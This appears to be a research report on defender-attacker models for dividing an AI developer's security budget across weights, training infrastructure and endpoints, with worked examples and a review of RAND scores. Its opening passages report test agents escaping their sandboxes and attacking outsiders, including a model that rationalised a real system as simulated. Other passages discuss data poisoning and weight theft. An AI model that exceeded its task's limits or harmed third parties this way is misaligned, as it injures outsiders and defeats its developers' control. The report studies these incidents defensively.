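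Punishment is also a weak deterrent for an agent with little to lose. The organizers looked for volunteers for risky experiments among agents that had nearly used up their computing allowance or expected to be disqualified anyway.

A developer sets the goals of its own agents, an advantage it has over no other attacker. It can remove unsolvable tasks, explain how it will score the results and provide a way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 incident suggests that a way to give up matters, since that model attacked outsiders after it couldn't abort its task. Opus 4.7's reaction to hints about authorization suggests that clear limits on the task would help with some models. The instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did not define which systems were in scope.

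Better training also seems to help. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate was about 30 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. These newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their rate on real systems could be lower. It could also be higher if they are willing to convince themselves that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 was.

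### Third parties as targets

The loss in a defender-attacker model is usually the defender's own, so a developer that uses one to divide its budget gives no weight to harm to outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, would not have appeared on a list of OpenAI's assets. Attackers of every kind reached outsiders in 2026. The Russian group reached hotel guests through Wi-Fi suppliers, and the criminals reached a software provider's customers through the provider. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude, sometimes with confidential data in them.

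Counting these losses can change the allocation. Suppose a developer can pay for either better protection for its weights or better isolation for its tests. It expects one attempt to steal the weights and one attempt by its own agents to escape. A theft would cost the developer $100 million, while an escape would cost it $10 million and outsiders $200 million. Each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding without the matching measure and a 10% chance with it.

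| The developer pays for | Its own expected loss ($ million) | Outsiders' expected loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 100 | 155 |
| Protecting the weights | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| Isolating the tests | 51 | 20 | 71 |

A developer that counts only its own losses should protect the weights, but isolating the tests is better for the developer and outsiders combined. The developer should switch to isolating the tests once it values a dollar of outsiders' losses at more than 45 cents. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation could move it part of the way to that threshold.

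Anthropic lacked an ordinary protection. It believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if it had cut the test environments off from the internet as it intended. The safeguards that block customers' hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would also have stopped the three main incidents, but Anthropic ran the models without such safeguards because it was testing their hacking skills.

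A developer's defenses can also hurt outsiders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

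## Published models of spending on software and AI security

Most published models of spending on software security start from an attack graph, a map of how an attacker could move through a computer network. Each point on the map is a position the attacker might hold, such as control of a workstation, and each link is a step from one position to another. The defender buys controls that make particular steps less likely to succeed. The attacker's chance of reaching the target along a route is the product of the chances of its steps, so the defender's problem is:

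minimize over affordable sets of controls [ maximum over routes of (product of the chances of the steps) ]

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a database that an attacker can reach from outside in four ways: directly, through a router, through a workstation, or through the router and then the workstation. Suppose that every unprotected step is certain to succeed, and that the defender can afford two of these four invented controls.

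| Control | Steps it protects | Chance that a protected step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened database interface | Outside to database | 0.3 |
| Two-factor login | Outside to router, outside to workstation | 0.4 |
| Router firewall | Router to workstation, router to database | 0.1 |
| Phishing training | Outside to workstation | 0.2 |

| Controls bought | Direct | Router | Workstation | Router, then workstation | Attacker's best chance |
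|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two strongest (firewall, training) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The two that protect the most steps (login, firewall) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Login and hardened interface | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both rules of thumb leave the direct route open. The best plan leaves out both the strongest control and the one that would almost close the routes through the router.

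Attack-graph problems are often intractable, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026). This version is easier because taking logarithms and using the dual reduces it to a single problem, as in the Yuma border model. A solver that Malacaria and two colleagues published in 2019 usually finds the best plan for a graph with 20,000 points in under four minutes.

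### Optimizers, rules of thumb and language models

Malacaria and Zhang used that solver to test whether language models can choose a security budget. They drew seven attack graphs from documented kinds of attack, including ransomware, a poisoned software update and a break-in at an industrial plant. The graphs range from 6 points and 2 routes to 30 points and 44 routes. Each graph was tested at three or four budget levels, for a total of 27 problems. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each proposed a plan for every problem. The researchers compared these plans with the exact optimum, the two rules of thumb above and a deliberately bad plan.

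The exact plan necessarily had the lowest risk every time, because the solver minimizes the same risk that the researchers measured. The language models' plans were all close to the optimum on the four simpler graphs, but there was a clear gap on the three larger ones. The rules of thumb did worse than the language models and were less consistent.

Part of that gap may come from missing information rather than weaker reasoning. The language models saw only ratings of high, medium or low for each control's effectiveness and for the confidence in that estimate. The solver and the risk calculation replaced these ratings with numbers from 0.1 to 0.9 that the models did not see. Those numbers are assumptions, and Malacaria and Zhang say that nobody can observe the true effectiveness of the controls. The optimum is therefore only the best plan for the assumed numbers.

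The language models were much worse at judging plans than at making them. The four models graded every plan from 1 to 6 without knowing who had made it. On average, the optimum scored 4.82, the language models' own plans 4.29 to 4.63, the rules of thumb 3.91 and 3.55, and the bad plan 1.76. A correlation of −1 between grades and risk would mean perfect agreement, but the correlation weakened as the graphs grew, from −0.87 on the smallest to −0.27 on the largest. Labeling the bad plan "optimal" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44. When the researchers asked for numerical scores and did not mention reducing risk, the mislabeled bad plan outscored the real optimum 71 percent of the time.

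The language models did better when they wrote software to solve the problem. On 36 random graphs with 10 to 90 points, all four programs found the best plan whenever they finished. Gemini's program ran out of time on seven graphs and ChatGPT's on one. A security team would probably get better plans by having a language model write or run an optimizer than by asking it which plan looks best. The graders were models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may be harder to fool.

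### Attackers who change route

The attacker in these problems chooses one route and makes one attempt. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), an attacker who fails at a control can try it again or move to another, and wants to reach the target as soon as possible. The defender divides a fixed total amount of strictness among the controls, because very strict controls also hinder legitimate users.

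Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, model an attacker who is already inside the system. The defender has a limited number of detectors to place on an attack graph, doesn't know where the intruder is, and treats every position short of the target as equally likely. The defender checks the detectors at random times, and the intruder advances between checks. They solve the problem for an intruder who knows where the detectors are, one who has only beliefs about their locations, and one who knows nothing about them. On graphs of a test network and two industrial robots, optimized placement clearly outperformed simple rules, and limiting what the intruder could learn helped the defender. The paper considers only fixed placements because random ones are often difficult for security staff to carry out.

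These models assign a target the same value whatever the attacker does after reaching it. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) instead calculates the physical damage. An administrator splits a power grid's control network into more compartments, an attacker breaks into a limited number of them and switches off whatever they control, and the grid operator reroutes power. In the paper's example, an attacker needs three break-ins to seize all of one substation's equipment before the split and five after it. Dividing the network optimally reduced the damage from the worst attack by 31 percent on a 9-bus test grid and by 56 percent on a 30-bus one.

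The same kind of game can divide a bug-hunting budget. *VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game to decide where AI agents search the Linux kernel for flaws. On 847 known flaws, the agents' severity-weighted score per unit of budget was 1.4 times that of similar agents without the game and 2.7 times that of fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails. The language model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, which would inflate the comparison with fuzzing more than the comparison with other agents.

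In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), the attacker picks the most exposed route and chooses how much effort to put into it, stopping when another unit would cost more than it gains. Protecting that route therefore lowers both the attacker's effort and the chance that each unit of effort succeeds.

### The race to find a flaw

An attack graph lists weaknesses that the defender already knows about. With AI systems, much of the work is finding weaknesses, because an attack can depend on the wording of a request, the conversation before it, or a document the model reads. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study how much a defender should spend on finding and repairing these weaknesses.

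Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given open attack with probability at least ε, and every repair works permanently. Then the chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to close them all with 95 percent confidence.

Repairs that stop a whole family of similar attacks greatly reduce the testing needed. If each test hits one of 1,000 attacks at random and each repair stops only that attack, fixing all 1,000 takes about 7,485 tests on average. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29.

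But longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible. Even if the defender eventually fixes each one, there may always be another that is still open, so the defender also has to consider whether anyone will look for it.

Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race. The defender first chooses two speeds. It finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them at rate m, and it ends break-ins at rate μ, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both speeds and chooses an amount of search effort a, which costs c_A per unit and finds a flaw at rate ra. The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), and access is worth v per unit of time. The attacker's expected gain is:

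U(a) = (v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − c_A·a

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The best effort is therefore the point where the next unit's gain equals its cost:

vrm / [μ(ra + m)²] = c_A

Solving for a gives the attacker's best response:

a* = (1/r) · [√(vrm/(c_A·μ)) − m], or zero if this is negative

The bracket is zero or negative exactly when

mμ ≥ vr/c_A

Under this deterrence condition, the attacker's first unit of effort gains vr/(mμ), which is no more than its cost, c_A. The condition depends on the product of discovery speed and repair speed, so a defender can make up for slow discovery with fast repair. The required product rises when the attacker's search becomes cheaper or more productive, and halving c_A doubles it.

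Majumdar and Chavan mostly use v = 4, r = 1 and c_A = 1, with both of the defender's speeds starting at 1. The threshold vr/c_A is 4, and the attacker's best effort is √4 − 1 = 1. At that effort, the attacker wins the race half the time and has an expected payoff of 4 × ½ − 1 = 1. The defender can deter this attacker by doubling both speeds or quadrupling either one.

Better discovery can at first make an attacker try harder. If c_A is only 0.125, the attacker's optimal effort rises from 4.7 to 8 as the defender raises m from 1 to 8, but the attacker's chance of winning still falls from 82 percent to 50 percent. So a rise in attempts after a developer improves its testing does not show that the testing has failed.

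### When deterrence costs too much

If the attacker is still active, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ stands for the threshold vr/c_A. The defender loses L for each unit of time that a break-in lasts and pays κ for each unit of extra discovery speed and η for each unit of extra repair speed. It minimizes

κ(m − m₀) + η(μ − μ₀) + (L/μ) · [1 − √(mμ/θ)]

where m₀ and μ₀ are the speeds it already has. The last term is zero once the attacker is deterred.

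Because of the square root, each improvement in discovery saves less than the one before. Just below the threshold, another unit of discovery saves L/(2θ). If that unit costs more than it saves, the defender should usually stop short of deterrence and accept some break-ins, unless repair is so cheap that it can deter the attacker by itself, which requires η to be at most Lm₀²/(2θ²).

With L = 8, κ = 1.5 and η = 2, and the other values as before, deterrence is affordable but not worth buying.

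| Plan | m | μ | Chance of a break-in | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Best plan | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's cost, with cheaper defenses (κ = 0.6, η = 1.2). The table compares the best plan with the best plan when the defender can't speed up repair. It combines their results with values calculated from their formulas.

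| Attacker's cost c_A | Best plan | m | μ | Chance of a break-in | Total cost | Total cost with repair speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Faster repair only | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 | 6.57 |
| 0.25 | Some of both | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 | 5.73 |
| 0.6 | Deterrence, with both | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0 | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 4 | Buy nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are very cheap, extra spending on discovery hardly helps. At an attack cost of c_A = 0.125, a defender who buys nothing has a cost of 6.59, and spending on discovery alone lowers it only to 6.57. Faster repair doesn't stop many break-ins either, but it makes them much shorter. This matters for AI developers because AI agents are making attacks cheaper.

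Majumdar and Chavan use illustrative parameter values that they did not fit to data on real attacks. Their simulations agree closely with the formulas, which checks the algebra but not the assumptions. Their claim that deterrence becomes optimal at c_A = 0.6 holds only for these values of the other parameters.

The advice to favor repair also depends on losses building up over time. This is true of a method of bypassing an endpoint's safeguards, which an attacker can use until someone blocks it, but not of stolen model weights, which the thief keeps. If a theft is worth a fixed amount V to the attacker however quickly the developer responds, μ drops out and the deterrence condition becomes m ≥ Vr/c_A.

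Repair speed matters again if a limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights take T days, because the developer may end the break-in before the copying is done. The thief then finishes with probability e^(−μT), and the condition becomes m·e^(μT) ≥ Vr/c_A. If copying takes 20 days, cutting the average response time from 10 days to 5 lowers the thief's chance of finishing from 14 percent to 2 percent, so the data limit and the response team are worth much more together than separately.

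Other assumptions about losses lead to different advice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget between detection and prevention in a financial system. In its model, the best plan spends nothing on detection once attackers are capable enough, because detection deflects attacks in a way that makes extreme losses more likely. The stronger this effect, the less capable attackers need to be before detection should get no funding.

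*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how much a company should spend on defense. In its model, the best spending per unit of AI deployed is √k − 1, where k is the AI's capability multiplied by the size of the loss from a breach. If k is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. Above that, the best spending grows more slowly than k, rising from 1 to 3 as k rises from 4 to 16.

### Security games for audits, evaluation and deployment

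The models so far divide money among controls or speeds. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to divide the time of the people and systems that oversee AI. They suggest three uses and list obstacles to each.

| Use | What the defender allocates | What the attacker chooses | Obstacles they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training data | Checks on samples and contributors | Which data to corrupt | Measuring how much a corrupted sample changes the model; contributors who collude; changes in the data over time; audit policies that partly leak |
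| Testing before release | Human experts and weaker models, spread over fields such as coding and medicine | A lightly checked field | Giving rare disasters enough weight; reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes; tasks made of several steps; little data on attackers |
| Deployment | Which model handles which task | A task given to a weaker model | Unknown risks that the operator must learn while running the system; an open-ended list of tasks; decisions in real time |

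Auditing is the closest of the three to an ordinary security game, because an attacker chooses which data to corrupt. Even small attacks may have serious consequences. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

Their proposals for testing and deployment let the "attacker" stand for either a malicious user or a chance failure, but the best allocation can differ between the two. Suppose unsafe answers would cause a loss of 6 in medicine and 4 in coding, and assigning a share of the reviewers to a field prevents that share of its loss. If failures in both fields happen by chance, assigning all the reviewers to medicine leaves a loss of 4, while dividing them 60–40 between medicine and coding leaves 4.8. If one attacker picks the field with the larger remaining loss, assigning all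 the reviewers to medicine still leaves a loss of 4, but the 60–40 division leaves only 2.4. A tester therefore needs to know whether failures come from attackers or from chance before deciding how widely to spread the reviewers.

Kim and colleagues propose a research agenda and haven't built or tested any of these games. Most of the obstacles in the table come from lacking a known list of targets and payoffs that staff can estimate, both of which the airport and port patrols had.

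### The Adversarial Discount

Defensive AI can itself give attackers a reason to invest in AI. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also wears down the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade a detector or flooding a security team with alerts. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, and h is how much the attacker's AI multiplies the attack's strength. The defender deploys an amount d of AI, s measures the information the AI works with, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit. As the attacker invests, h rises and δ falls. The fall in δ, called the adversarial discount, matters only if the defender has deployed some AI.

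Suppose q₀ is 20 percent, and the attacker can buy AI that doubles h and cuts δ to a quarter.

| Strength of defensive AI (δds) before the attacker invests | Chance of a breach before | Chance of a breach after | Attacker's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.5 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 20.0% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 12.5% | 10.3 |

A moderate amount of defensive AI raises the attacker's return on AI, and a large amount lowers it again. Bono finds the same rise and fall in the attacker's best investment when the discount is moderate. The defender is still better off with more defensive AI in every row, but the discount is a reason to expect less benefit than the first results suggest.

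Bono argues that defenders can shrink the discount by attacking their own systems with AI but can't remove it. Attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything.

The effect also depends on how many systems the defender has to watch and whether their alerts reach the same people. Bono calls the ratio of the attacker's marginal effect on the breach chance to the defender's the arms race ratio. Before either side invests, it is

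R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the initial strength of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of the defender's, and N is the number of systems. The exponent ρ is 1 if a fixed capacity to process alerts has to be divided among the systems and 0 if capacity grows with them. The share of each system's information that helps protect the others is γ.

Suppose R₀ would be 0.5 with one system, and an AI developer uses a fixed team to watch its weights, training infrastructure and endpoints, so N = 3 and ρ = 1. If the three groups share no information, R₀ is 1.5 and the attacker's next unit of AI has more effect than the defender's. Sharing a quarter of the information lowers R₀ to 1, and sharing all of it lowers R₀ to 0.5. Under these assumptions, a developer might gain more from letting its teams see each other's alerts than from buying more detection for each team.

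Bono's game has no leader, unlike a bilevel program, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium. Bono also argues that companies spend too much on private defenses, which partly push attackers toward other companies, and too little on sharing threat information, which helps everyone. This is an economic argument that Bono does not derive from the model. It would fit Zhipu's move from Claude to another company's model.

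### Links between weights, training infrastructure and endpoints

None of these models was built for a developer that must protect all three groups of assets with one budget. They differ in whether a successful attack on one asset helps the attacker reach another.

| Model | What the defender chooses | What the attacker chooses | Links between assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacaria and Zhang | Controls on steps | A route | Shared steps and controls, but only one target |
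| Kouam and Rass | Places for detectors | A route, adjusted along the way | Shared steps, with several possible targets |
| Arguello and colleagues | Compartments in a network | Compartments to break into | Through the control network and the power grid |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Speed of discovery and repair | Search effort | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Checks, reviewers or models | A target | None in the standard game |
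| Bono | Amount of defensive AI | Amount of attacking AI | Shared alerts help the defender, but break-ins don't spread |

Among these models, attack graphs come closest to describing an AI developer's situation. A developer could draw one with the weights, the training code and the endpoint as separate targets, each with its own value, and let a stolen credential lead to all three. The mathematics would hardly change, but the probabilities would be hard to get right, particularly if the model assumes that controls fail independently. Under that assumption, two controls that each stop 90 percent of attempts leave an attacker a 1 percent chance of success. If one attacker in 20 holds an administrator account that bypasses both, the chance is about 6 percent, and a third control that the same account bypasses would barely reduce it.

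There seems to be no published defender-attacker model of weight theft, at least among research preprints. Some economists have studied copying a model through its interface, as in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026). Weight theft appears in exercises where people act out an AI race between companies and states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves in all the games. These exercises show what players think they would do, but they don't compare defenses or calculate a budget.

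A model of weight theft would also have little data to estimate from, because no thefts have been confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A developer would have to rely on expert judgment, such as RAND's feasibility scores.

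## A worked allocation across weights, training infrastructure and endpoints

A developer can build a small defender-attacker model before it has good data and use it to find out which estimates its plan depends on. The example below has four attack routes and four protective measures, and all its numbers are invented. The attacker sees the defenses, then makes one attempt, using the route with the largest expected loss to the developer.

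| Route | Loss if the attack succeeds ($ million) | Chance of success | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: weights taken from the training cluster | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| R2: weights taken from the inference servers, which run the model for users | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| R3: sabotaged training run | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| R4: misuse through the endpoint | 15 | 80% | 12 |

Each measure multiplies the chance of success on one or two routes.

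| Measure | Cost (budget units) | Effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A: harden the training cluster | 2 | R1 × 1/3, R3 × 0.4 |
| B: harden the inference servers | 2 | R2 × 0.2 |
| C: cap outbound traffic | 3 | R1 × 0.4, R2 × 0.4 |
| D: monitor the endpoint | 1 | R4 × 0.25 |

If two measures affect the same route, their factors multiply. With A and C in place, the chance of stealing the weights from the cluster is 30% × 1/3 × 0.4, or 4%.

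### The best plan for each budget

Four measures make 16 possible plans. The table gives the expected loss on each route, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Cost | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| D | 1 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| A | 2 | 10 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
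| A+D | 3 | 10 | 25 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| B+D | 3 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| A+B | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| C+D | 4 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| A+B+D | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| A+C | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| B+C | 5 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| A+C+D | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| B+C+D | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| A+B+C | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| All four | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

With 2 units, the developer should buy A, which limits the worst-case loss to $25 million. With 3 units it should buy C ($20 million), with 4 units A and B ($12 million), and with 5 units A, B and D ($10 million). As the budget grows, the attacker's best response changes from the inference servers to sabotage, then to the endpoint, and then to the training cluster.

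The outbound cap (C) is the best purchase with a budget of 3 units and is not in the best plan with 4. It is the cheapest way to reduce both kinds of theft, but hardening both sets of machines costs only one unit more and also protects the training run. So, as with the town's garages, the best plan for a larger budget doesn't always include everything in the best plan for a smaller one. The cap returns to the best plan only when the developer can afford every defense.

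This affects the order of spending. Suppose the developer has 3 units this year, gets 1 more next year, can save unspent units, and expects one attack a year. If it buys the cap now, it can add only endpoint monitoring next year, and its expected loss over the two years is 20 + 20 = $40 million. If it hardens the cluster now and saves a unit, it can harden the inference servers next year, and its expected loss is 25 + 12 = $37 million. The second plan has a higher expected loss in the first year but a lower one in every later year.

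The benefit of each extra unit of budget also varies widely. The fourth unit cuts the worst-case loss by $8 million and the fifth by $2 million, while the sixth and seventh do not reduce it.

A developer with 30 measures would have more than a billion plans to compare. Logarithms keep the problem manageable by turning the products into sums, as in the Yuma border model:

minimize t

subject to t ≥ log(vᵣpᵣ) + Σⱼ xⱼ log mⱼᵣ for every route r

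with Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ B and every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

Here vᵣ is the loss on route r, pᵣ is the attacker's chance of success with no measures in place, and mⱼᵣ is the factor by which measure j multiplies that chance. The cost of measure j is cⱼ, the budget is B, and t is the logarithm of the worst-case loss. This is a mixed-integer linear program with one constraint per route, so a developer with a few dozen routes and measures should be able to solve it with ordinary software.

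With 3 units, the developer could do better by choosing among plans at random. If it picks C with probability 25/67, A+D with probability 27.5/67 and B+D with probability 14.5/67, the expected loss on each of the first three routes is about $15.1 million, compared with $20 million under the best fixed plan. This works only if the attacker can't see which plan is in place, since otherwise the expected loss is about $24.2 million. Randomizing is therefore a poor fit for long-lasting measures such as the outbound cap.

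### What a fixed forecast would buy

Suppose the developer looks at its past attacks and finds that 5 percent used R1, 5 percent used R2, 10 percent used R3 and 80 percent used R4. If it expects the same pattern to continue, the expected loss per attack under A+D is

0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 25 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.80 × 3 = 4.95

| Plan with 3 units | Expected loss at fixed frequencies ($ million) | Loss against an adaptive attacker ($ million) |
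|---|---|---|
| A+D | 4.95 | 25 |
| B+D | 6.15 | 30 |
| C | 12.70 | 20 |

Under this forecast, the outbound cap is by far the worst of the three because it does nothing about attacks on the endpoint, which make up most of the total, but it is the best against an adaptive attacker.

A real developer probably faces both kinds of attacker. Let p be the share of attacks that come from adaptive attackers, and suppose everyone else only ever tries the endpoint. The expected losses are:

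- A+D: 25p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 22p
- C: 20p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 8p

The cap is better when 12 + 8p < 3 + 22p, which is true when p is above 9/14, or about 64 percent.

That condition is hard to meet if the developer counts every attempt separately. Attempts to misuse an endpoint probably far outnumber attempts to steal weights, so p would be tiny and endpoint monitoring would clearly be worth buying. If the $15 million instead represents a whole year of misuse, the developer should count that year as one attack, and p could be much higher. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as one attack before it estimates anything else.

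With 5 units, A+B+D is the best plan for every value of p and also at the fixed frequencies, where its expected loss is 3.95. A developer that can't estimate p might do better to look for two more units than to argue about p.

### How far the inputs can move

The best plan leads the alternatives by the smallest margin at 3 units, so this case is a good test of the estimates. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with the others held fixed.

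| Input | Value in the example | C stays the best plan with 3 units if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a sabotaged run | $40 million | below $50 million |
| Loss from stolen weights | $100 million | above $80 million |
| Chance that sabotage succeeds | 50% | below 62.5% |
| Chance of theft from the training cluster | 30% | between 20% and 62.5% |
| Chance of theft from the inference servers | 25% | between 20% and 75% |
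| Factor by which the cap reduces theft | 0.4 | below 0.83 |
| Cost of the cap | 3 units | 3 units or less |

If a sabotaged run would cost more than $50 million, A+D is better than C, entirely because it hardens the cluster. Monitoring the endpoint doesn't change the worst-case loss, but it uses the third unit and helps against attackers who only try the endpoint.

The top two rows amount to a single condition. With the other inputs unchanged, the cap is best when a sabotaged run would cost less than half as much as stolen weights. A security team could ask its executives to make that comparison, which they may find easier than estimating two dollar figures.

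Small errors can also combine. A sabotage loss of $45 million and a success chance of 57 percent are each within their limits, but together they give an expected loss of $25.7 million, which is enough to make hardening the cluster the better plan.

The cap's cost matters more than how well it works. The cap would still be the right purchase with 3 units if it reduced the chance of theft by only a fifth. But if it cost 4 units instead of 3, the developer could do at least as well without it at any budget too small to buy everything. Experts disagree about both cost and effectiveness. Some of the experts RAND consulted called limits on the output of systems with access to the weights extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A cap set today may also not stay as effective, because compressing the weights makes theft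 faster, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

### RAND's estimates of what attackers can do

RAND's 2024 feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, are the most detailed public estimates of attackers' chances of success. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives a selection of these scores.

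| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading signals that hardware leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

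A developer can't copy these scores directly into the model. They describe one operation against an average technology company with SL1 protections, and most leading AI developers should be harder targets. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. Finally, each score describes the most capable attackers in the class. This matters most for OC3, where the 4 for bribery may be a poor estimate for a disgruntled engineer.

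Suppose a professional opportunist (OC2) has to trick an employee and then expand that access to reach the training cluster. The bands for these two steps are 60 to 80 percent and 40 to 60 percent, and multiplying them gives 24 to 48 percent. But RAND's experts were also meant to account for the attacker's ability to carry out any prerequisite attacks, so the second score may already include the first step. If so, the chance of completing both could be as high as 60 percent.

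In the worked example, the best plans for 3 and 4 units stay the same for any chance from 24 to 60 percent on that route. With 5 units, A+B+D is best up to 36 percent and A+C is best above that. The scores are therefore precise enough to choose a plan for 3 or 4 units, but not for 5.

The scale is least informative at the bottom. A score of 1 covers both a 0.1 percent and a 19 percent chance of success. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 percent in the first case and 88 percent in the second. A developer facing persistent attackers would need much finer estimates for unlikely attacks than for likely ones.

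RAND's report deals only with theft, so it also has no scores for sabotage or most misuse, which make up half the example. A developer could reuse the scores for stolen credentials and unauthorized access, since a saboteur has to get into the same systems, but would need separate estimates for the later steps of an attack.

RAND gives several reasons to think the scores are too low. There are probably attack methods that its experts don't know about. States also reuse tools they have already paid for. A flaw in a popular browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less. An analyst who estimates an attacker's options by dividing a budget by market prices will therefore underestimate what a state can do.

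As with the security levels, the experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. This suggests using a single number in the model for a criminal with stolen credentials and a wide range for a state with an agent on the staff.

### Other sources of estimates

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have collected newer expert judgments on algorithmic insights. Ten experts attended their workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten others contributed separately, and the researchers later interviewed eight experts. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether the developer could mitigate it, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score may mean that most experts think an attack is possible, not that they think it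 usually works. If all 20 experts believed that an attack would succeed one time in three, they might all call it feasible, and it would get the top score.

The panel's makeup probably affected the numbers as well. Three of the 20 members specialized in human intelligence and one in supply chain attacks. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth their cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A developer that runs its own panel should record the experts' backgrounds and solve the model separately for each group's answers. If every group's answers lead to the same plan, the disagreement doesn't affect the budget.

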